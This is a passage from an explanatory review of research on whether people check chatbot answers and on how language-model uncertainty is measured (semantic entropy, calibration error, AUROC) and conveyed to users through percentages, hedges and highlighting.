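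Being watched probably makes people check sources more often. Before the Theta experiment, the same researchers had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT on a video call. The participants checked sources in 30 of the 47 cases (64%) where sources were available. In four of those 30, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

People may also check an answer without using the links that come with it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that got half of them wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited, with their consent. Links from the chatbot accounted for only 1% of their visits to ordinary websites, so counting clicks on citations would have missed nearly all the checking in this experiment.

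Some participants did a lot of checking. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. These figures probably overstate how much people check at home, since participants knew they were being recorded and had a "Web Search" button in front of them.

People did not check wrong answers more often than right ones. Yazan and colleagues found no detectable relation between whether the chatbot was right and whether people looked elsewhere. When Theta gave no reasons, its users clicked links on 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to visit other websites if they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. But this suspicion was not a reliable sign of an error, because it also led them to reject right answers.

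In that experiment, visiting more websites was not associated with better answers, but consulting a second AI tool was. The researchers had taken each wrong answer from misleading search results, so a web search was likely to lead people back to the same mistake. The finding therefore doesn't show that a second chatbot is generally a better check than a web search.

### Evidence on the same page

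In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict of true or false, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two passages of evidence that opened on the same page, so reading them took much less effort than following a link. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no reasons, only the verdict and percentage restated.

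In this setting, 64% of people opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. They accepted 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of incorrect ones, an acceptance gap of about 38 points. The kind of reasons they read did not significantly affect what they accepted, and the gap was 37 to 39 points in all three groups.

People read less when the AI gave reasons. Without reasons, 83% opened every passage, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. But those who read less did not accept more wrong verdicts as a result, perhaps because these reasons quoted the passages and people could compare the reasons with the passages. Some participants said the reasons helped them notice errors in the AI's logic.

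People in the Theta experiment looked at the evidence much less often. The figures usually compared, 64% and 26%, measure different things: 64% is the share of people who opened everything every time, while 26% is the share of replies on which people clicked at least one link. A closer equivalent to the 64% is the 15% of Theta's users who clicked a link every time they had one, which makes the difference between the experiments even larger.

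Placement is only one possible reason. Theta's users were answering trivia questions, while Warren and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were about to publish a fact-check. These people chose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research", so someone with mild doubts could ask for more research even if they didn't think the verdict was wrong. In early trials, people had judged whether each claim was true, but they became absorbed in the evidence and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question.

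Participants also had only five minutes per claim, after which the evidence disappeared. The limit was meant to create some urgency and discourage people from searching elsewhere. Even so, with two passages to read and nothing else to do, participants could probably give each claim more attention than most chatbot answers receive.

A more serious limitation is that everyone had access to the evidence passages. Without a group that judged the same verdicts without them, we can't tell how much of the 38-point gap the passages produced. They are the most likely cause, since people reported using them in 68% of decisions and their own knowledge in only 20%. The gap also can't be compared directly with Theta's, because the two experiments used questions of different difficulty.

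People may be able to see that an answer matches a passage but have no good way of judging the passage itself. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that familiar names would not sway participants, and told them to treat all the passages as reasonably reliable. Participants still tried to guess the sources from the format, the language and, most often, the use of statistics. One usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". Nothing on the page identified a source, so the numbers alone had made the passages look respectable.

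### A friendly tone and a button to press

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a tool that takes even less effort than reading a passage. They had 477 people ask an AI assistant a health question, and it replied with misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State University, where Sundar works.

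People found the misinformation more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style weakens the common belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. Similarly, Yazan and colleagues' participants agreed more often with wrong answers from a chatbot that used emojis and cheerful phrases than with the same answers from a neutral one.

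Some of Liao and Sundar's participants had no way to check the reply. Others saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong, a verification button they had to press before continuing, or an optional verification button. According to McVerry, nearly half of participants checked the reply when they had the option. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, not among those who saw the warning icon.

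This is a much higher rate than for links, which suggests that people will make a small effort if the tool is obvious. But the participants had only one reply to deal with, from a product they believed they were helping to test. Someone who uses a chatbot all day might soon ignore the button. The experiment also had no true replies, so it can't show whether pressing the button widens the acceptance gap or just makes people suspicious of everything.

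### Questions in real conversations

Outside experiments, many people check an answer by questioning the chatbot that gave it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of real conversations, in which a chatbot answered and the user replied. In about three-quarters of the exchanges, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. An AI model sorted these replies into acceptance, checks (such as "What is your source?") and challenges (disputing the answer). A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it identified.

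Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and carried on without visible doubt after the rest. As in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, checking was uneven. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged the answer in more than 70% of the exchanges. These highly sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

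Many of the chatbots' replies sounded better sourced than they were. Almost 32% used phrases appealing to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. The true difference is probably smaller, because the software that searched for these phrases made mistakes and the saved records had lost some of the links users saw. Even after a correction for the software's mistakes, appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to one.

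This is the best evidence here of how people behave when no researcher has set them a task, though it comes only from users who shared their conversations. It is weak evidence of whether their scrutiny worked, because Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were right and the records omit clicks on sources and visits to other websites. A person who looked something up without mentioning it and then carried on would count as accepting the answer. Users who asked a question such as "Are you sure?" were also asking the same system that may have made the error.

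### When checking costs too much

People with professional reasons to check may still decide that it takes too long. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that links the claims in an AI answer to evidence in scientific papers. A language model first extracts separate claims from the papers, and software finds the sentences that might support each one. When someone asks a question, the tool splits the answer into claims in the same way and looks for claims in the papers that mean the same thing. The reader can then see which relevant claims the answer includes, which it leaves out, and where its evidence may lack support. Ordinary citations can't show omissions, because the answer has no sentence to attach them to.

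Twenty-six NASA researchers tested the tool by each editing two AI-written texts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler display that showed the source passage behind a highlighted sentence. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they left about as much of the AI's text unchanged as with the simpler display. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. A new answer took around 90 seconds to arrive, and the suggested time for each text was about 20 minutes. More than half of the participants mentioned time as an obstacle. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

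Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted changed words rather than corrected mistakes, so the result doesn't prove that PaperTrail failed to help participants catch errors. The participants were also unpaid and working on other people's papers, so they may have cared less than they would about their own. But they were experienced researchers, and although they became more sceptical, they didn't edit more. Members of the public would have less training and probably wouldn't be more patient.

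In the Theta experiment, people who clicked a link spent about one extra minute on the question and accepted about 13 fewer of every 100 wrong answers. If the same held for a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten, a person would have to check about 80 answers, which would take about 80 extra minutes, to avoid accepting one wrong answer. This rough estimate assumes that clicking caused the improvement, and it leaves out any right answers that checking would stop people from rejecting.

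Few people would spend 80 minutes to avoid one mistake about the population of Brazil, and that seems reasonable. But for a sudden severe headache, a minute of checking is trivial compared with missing a brain bleed. People seem to be poor at sensing which answers are wrong, but they can often tell which mistakes would be serious, so it makes more sense to choose which answers to check by the harm a mistake could do than by how doubtful they sound.

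## How can a model's uncertainty be measured and put into words?

People check right and wrong answers about equally often, so a reliable measure of uncertainty could help them focus their checking on doubtful answers. Researchers have tried to measure uncertainty using the probabilities a model assigns to its words, its own estimate of whether it is right, and how much its answers vary across repeats of the same question.

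### Word probabilities

A model picks each word using probabilities that also measure its confidence. These are easiest to use when the answer is a single letter. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives a probability of 0.60 to "C", 0.20 to the other three letters together, and 0.20 to words that aren't options. Software ignores those other words and rescales the rest, so the model's confidence in C is 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75%.

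Software usually scores a whole sentence by averaging the probabilities of its words. But "this is probably a migraine" and "a migraine seems most likely" split the probability between them even though they mean the same thing, and small words like "is" and "a" are easy to predict whatever the diagnosis. The average therefore partly measures how predictable the phrasing is. Many companies also don't reveal these probabilities for their best models.

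### Asking the model how sure it is

A chatbot can state its confidence as a percentage when asked, but it writes "85%" the same way it writes any other text, so the figure may not match the model's internal probabilities.

Self-evaluation means showing a model its finished answer and asking whether it is true. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured the probability that the model gave to "True" as its next word. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, did not use word probabilities, so they sent a second message asking the model how likely its answer was to be right. Either way, the model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it judges the answer as when it wrote it.

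### Asking the same question several times

Models usually pick words with some randomness, so asking the same question several times can produce different answers. The answers should vary more when a model is guessing than when its training text pointed strongly to one answer.

Semantic entropy groups a model's answers by meaning before measuring their spread, because counting different wordings of the same answer separately would exaggerate the variation. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the version by Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in which a language model compares each new answer with one member of each existing group. The new answer joins a group if it and that member imply each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. "The fund opened in March 1998" implies "the fund opened in 1998", but the second doesn't imply the first, so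 the two would go into different groups.

*HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula, in which each p is the share of answers in one group and ln is the natural logarithm:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Suppose someone asks ten times when a pension fund opened. Seven answers mean 1998, two mean 1996 and one means 2001:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

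Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Without grouping by meaning, ten different ways of writing "1998" would also give 2.30.

The entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so a person who got 2001 would see the same 0.80 as a person who got 1998, although only one sample in ten supports 2001. Showing each of them the share of samples that agree with their answer would probably be more useful.

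The result also depends on how much randomness the software allows. According to *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), too much randomness inflates the entropy, and too little can hide real inconsistencies. A long answer has to be split into single facts, and each fact needs its own set of samples, so checking a page of medical advice could take hundreds of runs.

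### Calibration error

To find out whether confidence figures are accurate, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that are right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

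If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 60 are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 20 points. If it gives another 300 answers with 95% confidence and 285 are right, that group has no gap, and the average calibration error across all 400 answers is only 5 points.

A reader can't tell from a model's average calibration whether a particular answer is right. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right could mark every answer 80% and have a calibration error of zero. The reader would see the same figure on right and wrong answers, so using it to decide which to accept would give an acceptance gap of zero. The average can also hide differences between subjects. If the model is right 95% of the time on history and 65% on pension fees, with equally many questions on each, "80%" is correct overall but 15 points too high on pension fees.

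Researchers also measure how well a model's confidence figure separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence figures score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

A confidence figure can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered. On maths problems, Claude's figures before answering had a calibration error of 19 points and an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance at predicting which problems it would get right. GPT-5.4's figures after answering had a larger calibration error, 32 points, but an AUROC of 0.75. Relabelling can correct steady overconfidence like this. If answers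 marked 95% are right 60% of the time, software can show 60% instead. But relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones when both have the same figure.

### How far the measures agree

The largest comparison of the methods here is *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026). The researchers tested 23 versions of open models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The probabilities of the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, verbal hedges such as "possibly", and then stated percentages. Some of these percentages were impossible to justify, such as a confidence below 25% in the best of four options.

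Asking the models for a hedge also made their internal probabilities less well calibrated. The average calibration error was 11 points when the models gave only a letter, but 28 points when the prompt showed examples of hedged answers and asked for one.

People rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from, so a smaller test without options may be more relevant. In that test, hedges did slightly better than average word probabilities, with calibration errors of 49 and 54 points respectively. Neither distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.55. The five models tested were small and answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly.

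Stated percentages did much better in Meyer and colleagues' test of two stronger models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 trivia questions.

| Measure | DeepSeek: calibration error | DeepSeek: AUROC | Claude: calibration error | Claude: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated with the answer | 2.9 points | 0.956 | 4.8 points | 0.937 |
| Self-evaluation afterwards | 13.3 points | 0.920 | 7.5 points | 0.959 |
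| Agreement with three more answers | 6.4 points | 0.765 | 14.4 points | 0.790 |

These impressive numbers could change a lot with a few different answers, because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight. Meyer and colleagues also found that asking for the self-evaluation in a different but equivalent way moved it by 4 to 8 points on average. Before they corrected mistakes in the test's answer key, the models appeared to be right 86% and 88% of the time instead of 91% and 92%, which would have made them look more overconfident than they were.

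Stated confidence is much less useful when a model gives nearly every answer the same high figure. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an Apple model that runs on people's own devices and found that the model's stated confidence averaged about 99%. Comparing five sampled answers worked better than any signal that needed less computation. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In one part of the test, 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. The figures from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were more spread out.

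More capable models aren't reliably better calibrated. On a task of filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 12 or 13 points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but 27 points for Gemini 3, the second-best performer. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but the worst-calibrated model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest.

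Extra reasoning doesn't always improve calibration either. Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error on logic puzzles rose from 34 points before it worked through them to 47 points afterward.

Terranova and colleagues found that the training that turns a basic model into a chatbot made word probabilities and repeated samples better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worse calibrated. The same training improved the calibration of stated percentages and hedges.

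### Differences between languages

Across Terranova and colleagues' methods, models were better calibrated in English than in every other language tested, although the difference from French could be due to chance. Models also answered more questions correctly in English, but this explained only part of the difference in calibration.

Kale's experiment suggests that the subject of a question can affect calibration more than the language it is asked in. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 750 trivia questions in both English and Marathi, a language of western India. They also answered 201 questions that native speakers wrote from local news, such as which city a regional politician visited in 2023. The table shows the calibration error of the confidence the models stated after answering.

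| | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19 points | 19 points | 29 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 points | 12 points | 26 points |

On the local questions, the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.62. Kale cautions that the two sets of Marathi questions differed in other ways, so the local subject matter may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone asking about a local clinic or a regional tax rule should probably give a confidence figure less weight than someone asking for the capital of Germany.

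### Matching hedges to probabilities

"Probably" is easier to read than "73%", but it has no exact value, so software that turns confidence into words needs an estimate of the range each phrase suggests. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten native speakers of each language to read hedged answers and give the lowest and highest chance of being correct that each one implied. In English, the average range was 23 percentage points wide. They fitted a curve to the ranges for each phrase to show which probabilities readers found most plausible. For a new phrase, their software finds the most similar phrases that people have rated and averages their curves. Its estimates of a phrase's average probability were off by 7.5 points on average.

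*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses such curves to rewrite answers. Suppose a chatbot writes that a headache is "almost certainly" a migraine.

1. Software estimates how confident the sentence sounds, say 92%.
2. It corrects that figure using earlier answers that people have marked right or wrong. If answers that sounded this confident were right 65% of the time, the new figure is about 65%.
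3. It searches a list of hedges for those whose curves are closest to the corrected one.
4. A language model rewrites the sentence with one of them, perhaps as "this is probably a migraine".

The method can also start from word probabilities or repeated samples. In tests on five open models and three question sets, it reduced calibration error by up to 58% when the questions resembled those used for the correction. However, the ratings of how confident each hedge sounded came from language models rather than people, so the list may not match how readers understand those hedges.

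The correction is also a smooth curve that changes the confidence figures but normally keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. If a wrong answer had a higher figure than a right one before the correction, it will still have a higher figure afterwards. The method can stop a chatbot from sounding too sure in general, but it can't identify which answers are wrong.

### CLUE: explaining where the uncertainty comes from

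A percentage or a hedge shows that a model is unsure but doesn't explain why. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method that looks for the reason in the evidence. The model reads a claim and two or three passages, then decides whether the passages support the claim, refute it or do neither. CLUE measures the model's uncertainty by how its probabilities are spread over these three verdicts.

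CLUE then uses the model's attention, its internal weighting of words, to find pairs of phrases from the claim and the passages that the model linked strongly while reaching its verdict. Another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE gives the three most important pairs to the original model and instructs it to explain how they affect its certainty. A second version also reduces the model's attention to all other words while it writes the explanation.

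For the person with the headache, such an explanation might show that one passage recommends rest while another warns that a sudden headache needs emergency care. This is more useful than "60% sure" because the person then knows to tell the chatbot, or a doctor, how quickly the pain came on.

To test whether the explanations were faithful to the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the text. A faithful explanation should mention the words that strongly affected the model's uncertainty more often than those that barely affected it. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, ordinary explanations scored between −0.13 and −0.03 across three models and two sets of claims. The better version of CLUE scored higher, between 0.02 and 0.10, but the relation was still very weak.

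Twelve people also ranked the explanations for 40 claims. They ranked a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. But two of the three explanations for each claim came from CLUE, so random rankings would have put CLUE first about 67% of the time. The raters slightly preferred the less faithful of CLUE's two versions, perhaps because it read more naturally.

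CLUE explains only uncertainty that comes from the evidence. It can't show that a fact was missing from the model's training, and it has no conflict to report if both passages repeat the same mistake.

### Errors that a model makes every time

Suppose the pension fund opened in 1996, but all ten samples give 1998. The semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if 1998 were right. The word probabilities and the stated percentage may be high, since they come from the same model. None of these methods checks the answer against the facts, so none can reliably detect an error that the model makes every time with high confidence.

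Such errors are common on hard questions. Ding analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition maths problems, with 50 samples per question in each run. On the science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, but a smaller check of Claude Opus 4.7 found a rate of 36%. In Meyer and colleagues' much easier trivia test, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra samples, and Claude repeated two of its eight.

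A second chatbot may make the same mistake as the first. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got a science question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 15, about twice as often as Ding would expect by chance. So agreement between chatbots from different companies is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it may seem.

Repeated sampling is especially bad at detecting errors among confident answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which small models gave a probability of at least 95%, and more than 68% of the errors persisted across ten new samples. Agreement among the samples separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.54. The spread of probabilities in the model's final layer did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, so some trace of uncertainty remained inside the model even when its answers agreed. *When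 Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that sampling can even do worse than chance on errors a model repeats consistently. This can happen because a model may repeat such an error more consistently than many of its right answers.

Reasoning before answering can make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared otherwise identical models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

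In a long answer, one false statement can lead to others because the model treats it as part of the text to continue. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower on these later errors than on the first false statement in a run, though the later errors were nearly four times as common. If a chatbot invents a pension fund and then describes its fees, the claims about the fees may therefore look more certain than the claim that the fund exists.

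Rewording a question can expose errors that repeating it misses, but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that other errors recur however the question is worded. Finding those requires a source outside the model, such as a reliable page or a doctor.

A model's confidence can also mislead when the question is incomplete. If someone leaves out a symptom, as participants in Bean and colleagues' study did, a model could be confident and well calibrated about the headache described but would have no information that the real one came on in seconds.

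## What do people make of a confidence figure or a hedge?

A well-calibrated figure is useful only if the reader understands it and acts on it. Suppose a chatbot puts "85% confident" under its advice that a headache is probably a migraine. Nothing in the label shows that 85% is the chance that the answer is right, and people interpret it in other ways.

*When Should I Trust This?* studies how people understand such labels, using eight interviews, the survey of 1,000 US AI users mentioned earlier, and an experiment with 5,151 people.

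### What "85% confident" might mean

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. The interviewees saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine, with labels such as "high confidence" or "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

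| What the person thinks "85% confident" means | What they would still need to check |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | The whole answer, if a mistake would matter |
| 85% of the text is accurate | Each statement, to find the wrong ones |
| 85% of the text matches the cited source | Whether the source is right |
| Most of the sources agree | Whether those sources are reliable |
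| The chatbot has already checked the answer | Nothing |

A reader who takes a confidence figure of 85% to mean that 85% of the text is accurate would expect three errors in a reply with 20 statements. One who takes it as the chance that the whole answer is right would expect no errors in most replies. Someone who takes it as a measure of how well the answer matches its source might not compare the two, but would still have to decide whether to believe the source.

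The last meaning is the most dangerous. One interviewee explained it as "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". The usual ways of computing confidence don't check an answer against outside facts, so this person would leave the answer unchecked, wrongly believing it had been verified.

A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each interpretation is. Most of them preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact, though some found a percentage vague without an explanation of where it came from. One wanted 100% confidence for a question about a drug, but a well-calibrated chatbot could rarely offer that.

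In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 72% said the same about financial planning. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer.

### A small effect on first impressions

Each person in the experiment studied one screenshot for at least 30 seconds. In it, a chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a wrong answer, such as advice to water the plant every day or a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots had no indicator, while others had a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or icons with a sentence suggesting high or low confidence.

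The confidence indicators made little difference to people's ratings. People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by about as much. Percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, produced the lowest trust of any indicator, although the differences were small. Often an indicator did no better than none. People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others.

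The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect, as one would expect, because an indicator adds little once people know the result. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. At home, nobody reveals the result, so the small effect on trust before the reveal is the more relevant finding.

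Trust also fell further, on average, among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error especially harshly, and that chatbots should therefore lean towards caution. Part of the larger fall may be due to trust having started higher in that group.

The experiment can't show whether a reliable confidence figure widens the acceptance gap. Its figures were high on wrong answers as well as right ones, so they gave no indication of which answers were right. Participants also had no decision to make, and they might pay more attention to a figure if their own health or money were at stake.

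### What the model knows and the reader doesn't

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers. Across two experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

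The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were worse at telling them apart, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey.

In the second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed these phrases closely, but it also rose with length. It was highest for long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, lower for short ones of 24 to 34 words, and lowest for a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was. Yet people's average AUROC was no higher with long explanations (0.54) than with the bare statement (0.57).

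Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of answers whose phrases matched the model's internal confidence, to estimate what would happen if they always matched. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody had read a full set of matched answers.

Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could better tell which of the model's answers to doubt, but they didn't know the right answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

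The person with the headache is better off in this respect. Knowing that the chatbot's answer is doubtful is reason enough to call a doctor, so they don't need to work out the right diagnosis themselves.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

Small changes in wording can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this in a simulated trivia task. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% of those that began "I am sure it's".

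In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in a more realistic setting. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For two of the groups, half of its answers began with a hedge.

| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
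| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine points. Because exactly half of the AI's answers were right, this implies that the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones grew from roughly 28 points to 46. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers, and the figures don't suggest that they also rejected more right ones. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

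The hedges helped even though the researchers placed them at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. In the first-person group, people were about equally accurate on answers with a hedge (75.7%) and without one (73.6%). The hedges may have worked as a general reminder that the AI could be wrong. They also prompted some checking, as people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

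These hedges didn't noticeably slow people down, but they lowered willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave them out. People did slightly better with no AI, though a real search engine would presumably be right more than half the time.

A hedge on some answers may also make the answers without one seem more reliable. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

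### Fewer wrong answers accepted, and fewer right ones

Bo, Wan and Anderson got less encouraging results in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They asked 400 people to solve logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate how many beans were in a jar. People answered once on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had its uncertain words highlighted, and some gave guidance without stating the answer outright.

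These changes reduced overreliance, but generally by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect of the three and lowered people's opinion of the advice. Leaving out the direct answer encouraged people to rely on their own judgement when they should, but they took significantly longer. In some situations, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had chosen correctly.

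One likely reason the result differs from Kim and colleagues' is that Bo and colleagues deliberately chose tasks whose answers people couldn't look up. A warning gave participants a reason to doubt the advice but no way to check it, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web.

### The same hedge in another language

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, put 7,494 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and two Llama models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They told the models to include a phrase showing how certain they were. When GPT-4o used a phrase expressing near-total certainty, it was wrong about 15% of the time, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. When the Llama models used such phrases, they were wrong 39% and 49% of the time. Newer models would probably make fewer errors on these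 questions.

GPT-4o's phrases broadly followed the habits of each language. In Japanese, where speakers routinely use "I think" or "maybe", 59% of its phrases were weak. In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 42% in English.

In one study, bilingual people saw difficult geography questions with the opening words of a model's answer, and said whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, probably because readers discount a hedge they see all the time. This greater reliance cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedging in Japanese.

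A chatbot's English hedges therefore won't necessarily have the same effect in translation. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on answers with no expression of certainty even more than on strongly worded ones, so leaving out a hedge doesn't make an answer neutral.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A single confidence figure doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. A chatbot might be right that a headache is probably a migraine but wrong about how much of a painkiller is safe. An interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study suggested putting the less certain parts in bold.

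*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail for showing uncertainty. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, another saw a diagram of the reasoning steps with a percentage for each, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. A fourth saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could open the answer's links or search the web.

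| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 47.2% | 34.8 points |
| Whole answer | 76.8% | 56.3% | 20.5 points |
| Reasoning steps | 81.6% | 50.6% | 31.0 points |
| Words | 88.1% | 58.3% | 29.8 points |

The gap was narrower with all three displays, but these differences could be due to chance. Accuracy and time per question didn't change significantly either.

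Shading individual words made people agree with the AI significantly more often overall, possibly because the unshaded words looked safe. A false statement in ordinary wording may have little or no shading, because word probabilities depend partly on phrasing.

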